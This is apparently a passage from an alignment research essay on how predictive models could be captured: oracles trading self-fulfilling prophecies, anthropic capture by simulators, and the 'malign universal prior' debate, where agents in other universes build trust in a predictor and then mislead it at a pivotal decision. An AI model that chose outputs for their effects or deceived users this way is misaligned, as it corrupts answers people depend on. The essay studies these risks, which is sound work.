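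A shared random device would completely solve the problem in the fictional companies example. If it ensures that whenever one answer goes unread, the other does too, each oracle forecasts 6 again. Armstrong also suggested a decision rule that prevents the trade without a shared device. The oracle first predicts what everyone else would do if it gave some fixed default answer, then picks its real answer as if that choice had no effect on them. But the rule requires the oracle to identify which oracle it is. If it might be a copy in somebody's simulation, it may again choose the answer that would be best for all its copies to give.

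Hubinger and colleagues doubt there is a clean way to make a predictor ignore every such loop. Even in a world where their own predictor does not exist, it could reason that models trained in a similar way would make similar predictions, and so choose a prophecy that works for all of them. Their proposal to exclude every powerful AI would remove both the AIs that plant text and the rival predictors, provided the predictor treats that condition as true.

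### From simulated ancestors to anthropic capture

The danger from simulations grew out of an argument about people. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three things is true. Almost no civilizations at our stage survive to become technologically mature, or almost no mature civilizations run many simulations of their ancestors, or almost everybody with experiences like ours is living in a simulation. He writes $f_P$ for the fraction of civilizations that reach maturity, $f_I$ for the fraction of those that are interested in running such simulations, and $N_I$ for the average number that an interested civilization runs. The fraction of people who are simulated is then

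$$f_{sim}=\frac{f_P\,f_I\,N_I}{f_P\,f_I\,N_I+1}$$

If one civilization in a hundred reaches technological maturity, and one in ten of those runs a million simulations, 99.9% of people like us are simulated. Bostrom estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take between $10^{33}$ and $10^{36}$ operations, which a computer the size of a planet could do in a millionth of a second.

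He uses a *bland indifference principle* to get from this fraction to a belief about oneself. Somebody who knows that a fraction $x$ of people like them are simulated, and has no other relevant information, should assign probability $x$ to being simulated too. He compares this to a person who knows what percentage of the population carries a harmless genetic sequence but hasn't been tested for it, and who should take that percentage as their own chance of carrying it.

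Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* distinguishes five readings of this principle and argues that none supports the conclusion: two are false, two do not imply that we are probably simulated, and one implies it only with a further assumption that we have no reason to accept. The principle is most plausible when the minds have exactly the same information, which Bostrom calls the easiest case. Copies of a predictor with identical data fit this case well.

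Another objection is that a simulated observer can't trust its evidence about how powerful computers are. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* discusses this for people, and it applies equally to a predictor that knows the world only through text. But this doubt doesn't favour the view that the data are real, because a predictor that distrusts its evidence on these grounds already takes seriously the possibility that it is simulated.

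In a 2014 book, Bostrom used the term *anthropic capture* for a possible way to control an advanced AI. The AI suspects that it is in a simulation and behaves in ways that its simulators would reward. Hubinger and colleagues use the same term for a danger in which a hostile future AI runs many simulations of our predictor, and our predictor comes to expect whatever that AI would make happen next. This takes much less computation than simulating our ancestors, because the AI only has to supply the text that the predictor sees, not a planet full of conscious people. The AI would still need a motive, as the concealed AI does.

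### One rule gives 1% and another gives 91%

Suppose a predictor assigns a 1% chance to later AIs running 1,000 copies of its data. Otherwise, its data occur only once, in the real world. What probability should it assign to its data being a copy?

One rule is the *self-sampling assumption*, under which an observer reasons as if it were picked at random from the observers that actually exist. If the copies exist, the predictor is almost certainly looking at one of them, since there are 1,000 copies and one original. But under this rule the number of copies is no evidence that they exist, so the probability that the predictor is looking at a copy is $0.01\times 1000/1001$, or about 1%.

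The *self-indication assumption* also gives more weight to worlds that contain more observers in the same situation. The possible copies now have a weight of $0.01\times 1000=10$, and the original, which exists either way, has a weight of 1. The probability of being a copy is therefore 10/11, or about 91%.

| Number of copies, if later AIs run any | Copies not counted as evidence (self-sampling) | Copies counted as evidence (self-indication) |
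|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 99.99% |

Bostrom's formula also gives about 91%, with $f_P f_I=0.01$ and $N_I=1000$. In his formula, the 1% is a known share of many civilizations that really exist. Both rules then give about 91%, because the copies certainly exist. The rules disagree when the 1% is instead a measure of uncertainty about a single future. Bostrom says his principle applies only to the question of which observer you are, not to which hypothesis about the world is true, so by itself it would not raise the 1%.

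Both rules have awkward results. If copies count as evidence, simulators can make the predictor as confident as they like that it is simulated by running more copies. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion copies is enough to make it 99.9% confident. Under the self-sampling assumption, that confidence never rises above the original 1%, but the result depends on which observers are compared, and there is no agreed way to decide whether a copied text stream is the same kind of thing as a real one. A user worried about anthropic capture therefore needs to know which rule the predictor follows, but ordinary prompts are unlikely to reveal it.

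### Why an old date doesn't help

No wording of the prompt can rule out a simulation, because a simulator can show the predictor the same words. A simulation can also include officials who deny that AI exists. A letter dated 1900 is good evidence against a concealed AI, since nobody could have built one by then. But an AI running a simulation in 2200 can include a letter dated 1900 as easily as one dated 2100.

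An earlier section discussed a prompt about a disaster with a natural probability of 0.00001. Moving the date back reduced the chance that a concealed AI had staged it from 91% to 0.01%. Suppose the predictor also assigns a probability of 0.00001 to being in a simulation whose operators would show it this disaster. The simulation and the natural disaster are then equally likely, so the chance that something artificial is behind the prompt rises to 50%. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the probability the predictor assigns to being in a simulation sets another limit on how improbable a condition can safely be, and that changes such as using an earlier date can't lower that limit.

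The best a user can do is write an ordinary prompt. If simulators copy ordinary prompts about as often as real users write them, seeing one doesn't change the odds that it came from a simulator. But an ordinary prompt gives the user little control over the predicted world.

A concealed AI has to guess the prompt, but simulators in our own future may be able to look it up in old records. Users could delete their records to make the simulators guess too, though the predictor would need some reason to believe that the users had deleted them.

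### A simulation that never changes anything

A predictor can assign a probability close to 1 to its data being simulated and still make ordinary predictions. If the simulators faithfully reproduce human history, the next page of the journal is what a person would have written. Bostrom makes the same point about people. He thinks our best guide to how simulators have set up our world is ordinary scientific study of it, and that believing we are simulated should not stop us from making plans and predictions for tomorrow.

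Predictions change only if the predictor expects the simulators to intervene. Let $\sigma$ be its confidence that it is in a simulation, and $\delta$ the probability that, if so, the simulators replace this particular continuation with one of their own. Then

$$P(\text{text})=(1-\sigma\delta)\,P_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{text})+\sigma\delta\,P_{\text{altered}}(\text{text})$$

A predictor that is 91% confident it is being simulated, but expects simulators to alter the text in only one of 10,000 such cases, gives altered text a weight of 0.009%. A predictor that is only 1% confident, but certain that any simulators would intervene now, gives altered text a weight of 1%, about a hundred times as much. So the dispute about counting copies matters only to the extent that $\delta$ is substantial.

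Past data can lower $\delta$. If simulators replaced one continuation in a hundred at random, a predictor would see a thousand unaltered documents in a row only about once in 23,000 tries, so frequent meddling is easy to rule out. But a thousand unaltered documents are no evidence against simulators who wait for one chosen moment, because they would not have touched the earlier data.

The simulators would presumably choose a moment when the output matters. They would have little reason to copy a predictor that writes recipes, but more reason to copy one that people trust for alignment research. Asking for a complete solution to alignment might therefore raise $\delta$ as well as making the prompt less probable. The predictor would still have to work out which moment the simulators would choose and what they would write. Different simulators might also want different outputs. If ten groups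 each wanted their own article, no single group would control the output, but a user might still have reason to fear all of them.

Hubinger and colleagues describe an extreme prediction in which the people running the simulation suddenly alter the world. A user would notice text like that, but a normal-looking article with a hidden flaw would be much harder to spot and would serve the simulators better.

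### Refusing to give in

Perhaps the predictor could consider all of this and still ignore it on principle. Simulators run their copies only because they hope to influence the original. If they know that the predictor will never adjust its output to suit them, they have no reason to run the copies. People usually argue against paying blackmailers in the same way, because a reputation for refusing makes threats pointless.

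Hubinger and colleagues mention this hope but doubt that it suits a pure predictor. If the simulators alter the text in all 1,000 copies, a predictor that yields is right 1,000 times and wrong once, in the original. The reverse is true of one that refuses. A predictor that only reports the most likely continuation will therefore yield, because by its own estimate it is almost certainly in a copy.

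Refusing looks better only when the predictor considers how its refusal affects whether the copies are run. If the simulators could foresee the refusal, they might never have run the copies, and the predictor would be right in the only case that existed. But to act on this, the predictor has to choose its output for its effect on the simulators and accept a worse prediction in the situation it thinks it is in. It would then be an agent with a policy, and a system that picks outputs for their effects could also pick a self-fulfilling prophecy. The purpose of using a predictor was to avoid such a system.

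Refusing also might not work. The simulators might commit to running the copies whatever happens, so that their threat looks like a fact that nobody can change. They might also be unsure which predictors refuse, and run the copies to influence those that don't.

Developers do make decisions, though, so they could refuse blackmail in the predictor's place. Before training, they could commit to building only predictors that assume a fixed physical camera and so never consider simulated sources. The simulators would then have nothing to gain, and the predictor would need no principles about blackmail. The developers would have to build this assumption into the predictor itself, because if they only added a prompt line telling it to assume that its data are real, every simulation could include the same line.

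## The universal prior and the agents inside its programs

The simulators discussed so far would live in our own future. A *general inductor*, a predictor that considers every possible source of its data, would also consider sources that have no connection with our history. Theorists study this case through Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction in which the source could be any computer program. Some of these programs compute entire universes, and agents living in such a universe might choose what the program outputs.

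Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because it involves infinitely many programs, some of which never stop. *Learning Universal Predictors* calls this incomputability a significant barrier and lists existing approximations that need less computation. Solomonoff induction still matters because it makes precise the idea that a good predictor gives more weight to simple explanations. If agents could control its predictions, this weighting would be less safe than it looks. Whether trained networks resemble Solomonoff induction is a separate question.

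### Weighting every program

Imagine flipping a fair coin many times, writing down the results as ones and zeros, and feeding them to a computer as a program. Most programs produced in this way do nothing interesting, but every possible program has some chance of coming up. A given 10-bit program comes up with probability $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand, and a given 20-bit program with probability of about one in a million. The *universal prior*, also known as the Solomonoff prior, gives a string of data $x$ the probability that a random program's output starts with it:

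$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

$U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The sum covers all programs whose output begins with $x$, except those that are just a shorter such program with useless bits added to the end.

The predictor's probability that the next symbol is $a$ is $M(xa)/M(x)$. For example, suppose the data so far are 01010101 and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program repeats "01" forever, and a 16-bit program prints "01" four times and then only ones. The shorter program has 64 times the weight, so the predictor's probability that the next bit is 0 is 64/65, or about 98%. If the next bit is 1, the data permanently rule out the 10-bit program.

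The universal prior weights a program by its length, regardless of its running time. A program that takes a trillion years to print its first bit has the same weight as a program of the same length that prints it instantly.

### A limit on total error

Suppose the data come from some process $\mu$ that a program can reproduce, and that the shortest description of this process has $K(\mu)$ bits. Random coin flips spell out that description with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and the computer then outputs $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$. Therefore

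$$M(x)\ \geq\ 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

The universal prior always gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true process gives them, however long the data get. This property is called *dominance*.

Dominance limits how wrong the predictions can be. The predictor's *surprise* at a bit is $\log_2(1/q)$, where $q$ is the probability it gave that bit beforehand. A probability of one half gives one bit of surprise, and a probability of one in a thousand gives about ten. When the true process is deterministic, $\mu(x)$ is 1, so the predictor's probabilities for all the bits it has seen multiply to at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Its total surprise is therefore at most $K(\mu)$ bits, even over an infinite future.

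If the true process involves chance, even a perfect predictor is sometimes surprised. The limit then applies to the average extra surprise compared with a predictor that knows the true process:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\log_2\frac{\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{M(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right]\ \leq\ K(\mu)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is all the data before bit $x_t$. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves a version of this bound. Lang points out that the predictions eventually become perfect even if somebody chose the true process to make prediction hard.

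If a deterministic process has a 300-bit description, the predictor can give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 300 times, ever, and a probability of 1% or less at most 45 times. This is a very strong guarantee on the number of errors, but it doesn't limit how much harm those errors do.

### Predicting what somebody types

A program has to reproduce the predictor's data, which takes more than a correct theory of physics. Lang notes that a full hypothesis describes both the universe and the observer's location in time and space. For a language model, describing the observer's location means describing the camera.

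Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, lists four kinds of program that could predict what a person will type next:

- Simulate the person and their immediate surroundings.
- Simulate the whole Earth and read off what that person types.
- Simulate the universe from the beginning of time and read off the same thing.
- Simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and output what the person types in their simulation.

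A larger simulation can have a shorter program. A program that starts with a person in a room has to specify the contents of a brain, whereas the early universe may have been fairly simple. Since the prior doesn't penalize running time, a program can start with the early universe and run until the person is born. Xu thinks simulating the universe could be the shortest of the first three options, although the instruction for finding the typing would still be long.

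Although the fourth option seems absurdly indirect, an indirect program can still be the shortest. Xu illustrates this with an invented programming language that ignores every letter or digit of code unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Text inside quotation marks is exempt. The language is based on Python, whose `exec` command runs any quoted text as code. So the shortest way to write almost any long program is to type `exec` with each letter repeated ten times, then put a normal Python program in quotation marks. If the new language had a safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass that feature. Another universe could play Python's role if our data is easier to describe from inside it.

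### How agents could come to choose the data

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that such indirect programs might make up most of the universal prior's weight when people use it for an important decision. Xu's essay develops this argument, whose conclusion is that the prior is *malign*, meaning that agents with their own aims control a large share of its weight in important decisions.

The argument starts from the fact that a short program can run an entire universe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written it in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds about 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for a rule that reads data out of the grid, for a total of about 16 bytes, with a plausible range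 of 10 to 1,000.

The 8 bytes are the weakest part of this estimate. They are just enough to fill a square of 8 by 8 cells, and Xu offers no evidence that any pattern that small leads to intelligent life. But the argument only needs some universe with simple laws in which life evolves, and that could be our own instead of the Game of Life.

If such a universe runs for long enough, some of its inhabitants may become *consequentialists*, agents who choose actions for their effects. Consequentialists with many different goals would have reason to gather resources and spread, so Christiano expects them eventually to control most of their universe. They would also study its physics, and if they found that a very short program could produce their universe, they would realize that their own behaviour forms part of the universal prior. Their actions would then slightly influence anybody elsewhere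 who made decisions with that prior.

The agents might want to use this influence. Xu gives the example of people who ask the predictor which program they should write and run next. Agents who controlled the answer could get those people to write a program that serves the agents' aims, or even one that recreates the agents in the other universe.

To do this, the agents have to work out where a program would read its output from. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there is not. People could control this output by moving the iron, but the rule is complicated, so the program has little weight. Agents would look for places that are much easier to specify, such as a cell close to the starting pattern in the Game of Life. They could also use many places at once.

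A simple reading rule might start before any agents have evolved, but a later start need not take many bits to specify. An arbitrary hundred-digit number takes over 300 bits to write down, while "ten to the power of a hundred" takes far fewer. A rule could also start reading only when somebody produces a signal that never occurs naturally.

Next the agents simulate other universes, find a civilization that uses the universal prior for important decisions, and copy that civilization's data into their output channel. As long as the copy is correct, their program survives every update. Christiano calls this stage "getting our foot in the door", in a passage quoted by *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). When the civilization faces a decision the agents care about, they output what serves their aims instead of what would really have come next.

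A program that predicts correctly for a while and then misleads need not be longer than one that always predicts correctly. It would be longer if the programmer had to write the switch into the code, but here the program contains only the laws of a universe, a starting state and a reading rule. The plan to mislead comes from the agents' own reasoning, so, as Xu points out, it adds no bits to the program.

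The prior gives weight to every program that fits the data, so an ideal predictor takes the agents' choices into account because some program would compute them. Nobody in our world has to run the agents' universe. The agents don't need to know that anybody is using their program, and they never find out whether the plan worked.

Christiano suspects that some of these agents would just keep predicting accurately. Their programs would do no harm however much weight they had, like the simulators in the last section who never alter anything.

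### Counting the bits

Whether the agents matter depends on how the length of their program compares with the length of a program that simply simulates our universe and reads the data from our camera. Each bit of difference in length changes the odds between the two programs by a factor of two.

Suppose the plain explanation needs 100 bits for the laws of physics, including the starting state, and 200 bits to locate the data stream. The agents' explanation needs 100 bits for the laws of their universe, 50 bits for an output channel they control, and 120 bits for their choice of our data as the target.

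| | Plain explanation | Agents, if the target costs 120 bits | Agents, if the target costs 170 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Finding the camera or output channel | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Choosing our data as the target | none | 120 | 170 |
| Total | 300 | 270 | 320 |
| Odds of agents to plain explanation | | about a billion to one | about one to a million |

The agents lead by 30 bits in the first case, a factor of about a billion, and trail by 20 bits in the second, a factor of about a million. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. A 50-bit change in one unknown quantity can move the result from near certainty to near impossibility, and nobody knows how to measure that quantity to anything like this precision.

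Two hundred bits can pick one item out of about $10^{60}$, so the camera is one data stream among about $10^{60}$ that simple rules could read from our universe. Fifty bits can pick one out of about a quadrillion. The agents' output channel takes fewer bits to specify because they can go to a place that a simple rule would read from, whereas the people who built our camera were not thinking about which rules are short.

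If both universes are equally simple, the bits needed to specify their laws of physics cancel. The agents' hypotheses then get more weight whenever finding their channel and choosing their target takes fewer bits than finding our camera. A reviewer of Xu's essay similarly argues that these hypotheses get more weight because they need fewer bits for *bridge rules*, the parts of a hypothesis that connect the physical world to the predictor's data.

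Many features of the data add the same number of bits to both explanations. If a page contains a thousand random coin tosses, the plain explanation needs a thousand bits to specify them. Agents who simulate our universe can't know how our coins landed either, so picking out the right results also takes a thousand bits in their case. The totals in the table leave out these shared bits.

This cancellation also affects what we can conclude from another of Xu's calculations. He guesses that the data behind an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information about which universe, civilization and decision it is. Specifying a universe with agents might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes, which leaves almost a million bytes for making the agents more likely to want to influence this particular decision. Xu admits that this reasoning may be backwards. It suggests that agents could fit into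 the remaining programs, but their share depends on how their total compares with that of the plain explanation, which can use the same million bytes.

Specifying the agents' motives also takes bits. If only one such civilization in a thousand would attempt this, its explanation needs about ten more bits, and the lead in the first case of the table would fall to 20 bits, or a million to one. But every universe that produces suitable agents adds to their total weight, so a thousand equally simple ones would cancel that loss. Xu compares the argument to an existence claim because it needs only one simple universe with agents who want to influence us, even if most agents are uninterested or too complicated.

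### Why important decisions are cheap to pick out

The least intuitive entry in the table is the number of bits needed to specify the target. Christiano argues that agents in another universe can find our data stream with fewer bits than expected because they don't have to search among all data streams. They would otherwise seem to need at least 200 bits, since our stream is just as obscure to them as it is to a program that searches our own universe.

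One way to shorten the list is what he calls the *anthropic update*, a conclusion the agents draw from their own situation. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so there are many versions of the universal prior, each favouring different universes. Agents have little influence over people whose version makes the agents' universe complicated, so they can ignore those people and concentrate on the ones whose version makes it simple. Whichever version we used, some universes would have short programs, and agents in those universes would have reason to concentrate on us.

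Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version that suits a given group of agents. Leaving out the others saves the agents 20 to 30 bits. He also guesses that one decision in a thousand is important enough to bother with, which saves another ten. If picking our data from the full list would take 160 bits, saving 40 reduces this to the 120 in the table. Without the savings, the explanation involving the agents would be 10 bits longer than the plain one instead of 30 bits shorter.

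Vlad Mikulik's 2018 clarification of the argument explains why the search itself takes so few bits. He compares a program that contains a reasoner with the *intended generator*, the natural source we have in mind when we look at the data. For a camera, the intended generator is a simulation of our universe plus the point where the camera takes its readings. Mikulik claims that, for some data, specifying a reasoner who decides to output the data takes fewer bits than specifying the intended generator.

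The reasoner can achieve this because the universal prior doesn't penalize thinking time. It could simulate an enormous number of civilizations, look at how each one uses the universal prior, and keep only the data streams on which a pivotal decision depends. The reasoner works out what counts as a pivotal decision and where one occurs, so the program only has to account for which item the reasoner picks from the final list. If one data stream in a quadrillion matters, discarding the rest means the choice takes about 50 fewer bits.

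The plain explanation could in principle take the same shortcut, using a program that looks for important data somebody is trying to predict and reads those data without involving any agents. Christiano thinks that this would usually take more bits, because the program would have to specify what makes a decision important and describe the version of the prior in use. Critics dispute this, and they also question whether agents could identify their own output channel from the inside. *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* raises the further objection that the agents live inside computable programs and so cannot literally simulate anybody who uses an uncomputable prior.

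Mikulik says that if the argument works, it's still unclear which continuation of the data would get the most weight. Different agents might favour different continuations, and some might even favour the true one. The prior's weight would then depend mainly on what the agents want, and would no longer reflect the world that the data came from.

### How often the agents can mislead a predictor

The error bound limits this kind of manipulation. If our universe and camera have a description of $K$ bits, the predictor's total extra surprise is at most $K$ bits, whatever any agents do. Agents therefore can't manipulate the predictor endlessly, but they can still cause a few well-chosen false predictions.

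The first case in the table shows how much room there is, if we assume that our data are deterministic. After a long stretch in which both explanations predict correctly, the plain explanation has a weight of $2^{-300}$ and the agents' explanation has a weight of $2^{-270}$. If we ignore all other programs, the predictor's total surprise so far is about 270 bits, and the bound is 300. The agents can therefore cause about 30 more bits of surprise, which equals their lead over the plain explanation.

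They can use up all of it at once. Before the decisive bit, the predictor assigns almost all the probability to the agents' value and one in a billion to the true value. If the true value then appears, the agents' program no longer fits the data, and the predictor discards it. Its predictions then come from the plain explanation and are reliable from that point on.

Agents could also spread out their lies. The same 30 bits allow three occasions on which the predictor gives the truth a probability of about one in a thousand, or 30 occasions on which it gives the truth a probability of one half. A deterministic program can mislead only once before the data contradict it, so repeated lies would have to come from several programs, with some groups of agents waiting longer than others to lie. In general, the predictor's total remaining surprise is at most $\log_2(1/P)$, where $P$ is the current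 posterior probability of the true explanation.

The agents choose when to make a mistake, so even one in a lifetime of predictions could be disastrous, although that record would be excellent for most purposes. The bound counts a wrong bit in a weather report the same as a wrong bit in the design of a powerful AI. If people build that AI and lose control of it, the predictor's accuracy afterwards no longer helps them.

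The bound gives even less protection when the user asks the predictor to write something. It applies to data from the true process, which gradually rule out wrong programs, but a user who samples an article never sees the one the true process would have produced. Once the user has sampled the first altered word and added it to the text, the agents' program fits that text, and the plain explanation may fit it less well or not at all. The agents could then write the rest of the article without the predictor ever recording an error.

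The agents are much less of a problem when the odds are against their supplying an answer. If those odds are a million to one, a user who asks a thousand independent questions has about a 0.1% chance of getting even one answer from them. That risk is small enough to accept for ordinary work, though perhaps not if a single bad answer could be fatal.

### Agents outside the world in the prompt

A "no AI" condition describes the predicted world, which is ours or a version of it. These agents live in another universe, which may have different physics and no planet like Earth. That universe can be full of advanced AI even if nobody in the predicted world ever builds a computer.

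In the example of the journal from the world without chip factories, the agents' program has weight only if it outputs the same newspaper reports and journal pages that the user put in the prompt. If it does so as often as the plain explanation would, the likelihood ratio is one, and the prompt doesn't change the odds. As with simulators in our own future, official denials and earlier dates don't help.

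An improbable condition can raise the probability that the agents are writing the output, as it does with a concealed AI. Suppose the agents' explanation starts 20 bits behind the plain one, which is odds of about one to a million, and the user then reports a disaster with a natural probability of 0.00001. The plain explanation loses about 17 bits. If the agents had foreseen the prompt and were certain to output these reports, their explanation would lose nothing. The odds would rise to about one to ten, giving the agents a 9% chance of writing the article. If they had to guess the disaster and were right only one time in 100,000, their explanation would also lose 17 bits, and the odds would stay at one to a million.

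A request for alignment research is also more likely than an everyday question to be on the agents' short list of targets, because an important decision may depend on the answer.

These agents would remain even if a user could set facts directly, which would be enough to remove a concealed AI. The user could specify that no AI ever exists in our universe, past or future. This would exclude text planted by later AIs and simulations run by our descendants' machines. But it would still be consistent with a program in which agents from another universe simulate our AI-free world, copy its data and then change one article. To exclude that program, the user would also have to specify where the data come from, for example by building the predictor to assume that they come from a fixed physical camera.

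## Disputes over whether the universal prior is malign

Christiano's argument requires agents inside a program to find where the program reads its output, decide that controlling that output is worth the trouble, and work out what somebody who uses an uncomputable prior will do. Their program must then outweigh the plain explanation of the data. Critics have attacked each step. Others accept every step but deny that a predictor that believes in such agents is making a mistake.

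Most of this debate took place in forum posts and their comments. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025. The arguments are mostly informal, and the numbers in them are guesses.

### Finding the output from the inside

A 2021 reply to Christiano claims that the agents could never find their output channel. It treats each program as a *Turing machine*, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes according to a table of rules. The agents' universe exists on the machine's work tapes. The machine writes its output on a separate tape that has no effect on their universe, so the agents can't see it. They could learn every law of their physics and still know nothing about the rules for output, because for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely one writes a 0 instead.

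In the reply's example, a machine has 80 output rules, each of which writes a 0, writes a 1 or does nothing. Specifying the right one of the $3^{80}$ possibilities takes about 127 bits. No strategy, however clever, can guess a random value better on average than its probabilities allow. According to the reply, a conspicuous spot in the agents' universe is also a bad place for a signal, because if such a simple spot supplied the data, a simpler program could probably have produced the same data. The agents should therefore expect their output to depend on complicated parts of their world, which take a lot of resources to control.

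Christiano answered that the agents can do at least as well as guessing at random, since that is one of their options. They only need a better chance than our camera has. The possibility that a machine swaps 0 and 1 halves the chances of both explanations, which leaves the odds between them unchanged. In his example, which uses invented numbers, one output rule in $2^{1000}$ reads a particular camera on Earth and one in $2^{600}$ reads the highest-energy events in the universe, so agents who control those events lead by 400 bits.

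In another of his examples, set in the Game of Life, a computer file might consist of the magnetization of a small part of a disc, which is itself a huge pattern of cells moving across the grid. An output rule that reads the file has to describe all of this. Agents who understand their physics could instead write the same data into a single cell, one bit per time step. A few random entries in a rule table would never read a camera, so the relevant comparison is between long output rules, many of which read things that agents can control.

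The critic also worried that agents who don't know the code might push a prediction the wrong way. Suppose they want the next bit to be 1, and they encode the data as photons of two frequencies. If they are wrong about which frequency means 1, their program also reverses every earlier bit, so it fails to match the data so far and the predictor discards it. Only programs whose agents guessed the code correctly remain when the important bit arrives.

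The agents' ignorance of the channel therefore puts them at a disadvantage of some number of bits but does not rule them out. The critic's argument would succeed only if this disadvantage were larger than the number of bits needed to locate our camera, and independence between the tapes doesn't show that it is.

### A program that needs no agents

The same critic also discussed the possibility, raised in the last section, of a program that finds important data without using agents and then continues the data accurately. Such a program would have the same advantage as the agents, but it would contain no agents with a reason to lie.

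Christiano had expected such a program to be longer because it has to describe the prior. Even a simple interpreter, he argued, is more complicated than the simplest universes one can write in the same language. The critic thought that agents face the same overhead and estimated the length of each step:

| Part of the explanation | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10 to 50 |
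| The program has not produced output before they are ready | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| They guess an output channel they can control | 40 | 18 to 150 |
| They decide to copy important data into it | 15 | 8 to 35 |
| They decide to mislead at some point | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| Total for the agents | 96 | |
| A program that searches for important data directly | 30 | 18 to 100 |

The critic thought an hour's work might move each estimate anywhere within its range. By the central estimates, the honest program is 66 bits shorter, so it gets about $7\times10^{19}$ times the weight.

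Christiano replied that the comparison was unfair because one program searches many universes for something interesting, while the other has to start from a particular universe and a particular channel. He said the first program should instead be compared with one that also searches many universes, but for a conspicuous pattern that agents could have made on purpose. The critic agreed that such a program would need far fewer bits than those in the first three rows, and tentatively put the two searches within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

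That leaves 20 bits for the agents' decisions, which is equivalent to assuming that only one civilization in a million would carry out the plan. Christiano found this surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible". He added that a program searching for deliberate signals would mostly find civilizations that had already decided to send them, so most of the 15 bits for that decision might not be needed.

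Redescribing one program thus removed most of a 66-bit gap. The remaining lead is smaller than the uncertainty in several individual rows of the table, so these estimates can't support a confident claim that either the agents or the honest program wins.

### Whether the agents would bother

Even agents who could control the output might choose not to. In 2018 the pseudonymous writer X4vier published the post *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign*. In the discussion under it, X4vier argued that the agents would need to simulate all kinds of universes, find the important decisions and study their own output channels. In return they would get only a little influence, shared with rivals who want the opposite. They might prefer to use the same resources to simulate happy copies of themselves.

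Christiano replied that competition limits how many agents take part only because so many already have. If few agents manipulated the prior, there would be a lot of influence to gain, and more agents would find it worth trying. The returns become small only once manipulators control most of the weight, and by then the prior is malign. He also expects rival agents to bargain and share the influence, though he calls this a minority view. X4vier accepted these replies.

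Agents can also reduce the resources they expect to use by deciding at random, early in their history, whether to carry out the plan. If they carry it out with a probability of 1% and otherwise forget about it, their explanation becomes about seven bits longer. The 2021 critic objected that a rational agent that values something a little doesn't normally decide at random whether to act as if it valued nothing else.

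Christiano replied that it can make sense here because influence isn't proportional to weight. If the agents' explanation has 1,000 times the weight of the plain one, they control 99.9% of the prediction. If they act in only half of the cases, they still control 99.8%. With a 1% chance of acting, they control about 91%, while expecting to give up only a hundredth as much. This works only for agents whose explanation starts with much more weight than the plain one. If the two had equal weight, agents with a 1% chance of acting would control only about 1% of the prediction.

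The critic also thought that misleading the user would be suicidal for the agents, since the user would stop running a program whose prediction had failed. Christiano replied that nobody has to run the agents' universe, so it doesn't end when a prediction fails. But he acknowledges that, if so, the agents' choice affects the user only because the user's reasoning about them reflects it, and some agents may not regard that as a reason to act.

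Christiano also conceded in the 2018 discussion that agents may need an exact simulation of our history to predict our data as well as the plain explanation does, and that exact simulations could take a great deal of computation even for them. An explanation that relied on a merely plausible history would lose a little weight with every page of data. If it lost a thousandth of a bit per page, a lead of 30 bits would be gone after 30,000 pages. He allowed that the universal prior might therefore be harmless after conditioning on enough real data, though he thought the largest universes would probably have enough computing power for the exact simulation.

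### An uncomputable prior inside a computable world

In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that agents inside programs can't simulate anybody who uses an uncomputable prior. Nostalgebraist reasons that if the agents search other universes for people making decisions, they can only find people who use some computable substitute for it.

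Any substitute for the universal prior that gives answers in reasonable time has to favour fast programs or stop slow ones. A program that runs a universe until life evolves is extremely slow, so it has hardly any weight in the substitute. The agents in that universe therefore have little influence over the substitute, though they may be able to compute what it does. They can influence the universal prior, because running time doesn't matter there, but they can't compute what it does.

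Simulating the user poses a further problem, because the user's method considers many programs, including the one that contains the agents. To watch the user at work, the agents would have to simulate a universe that itself runs a copy of their own, including all the galaxies that have nothing to do with the decision. Each layer makes the simulation slower. By the time it reached the moment when the user reads the agents' output, that moment would be far in the agents' past. The agents could perhaps predict the user without simulating every step, and nostalgebraist agrees that they might guess which channel the user will read. But to choose what to write there, they would need to forecast the user's world over a very long time.

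Commenters replied that influencing a process often takes far fewer resources than running it. One imagined ten experts advising a government. An expert who wants more influence can guess how officials decide whom to trust and exploit the other experts' weaknesses, without building a second government and hiring copies of the ten experts. A given problem nearly always has more efficient algorithms, so the agents only have to find one that predicts the user's decision well enough. nostalgebraist had said that such a gap between using the prior and understanding it would be very interesting if it existed. The commenter thought such gaps were too common to need special proof.

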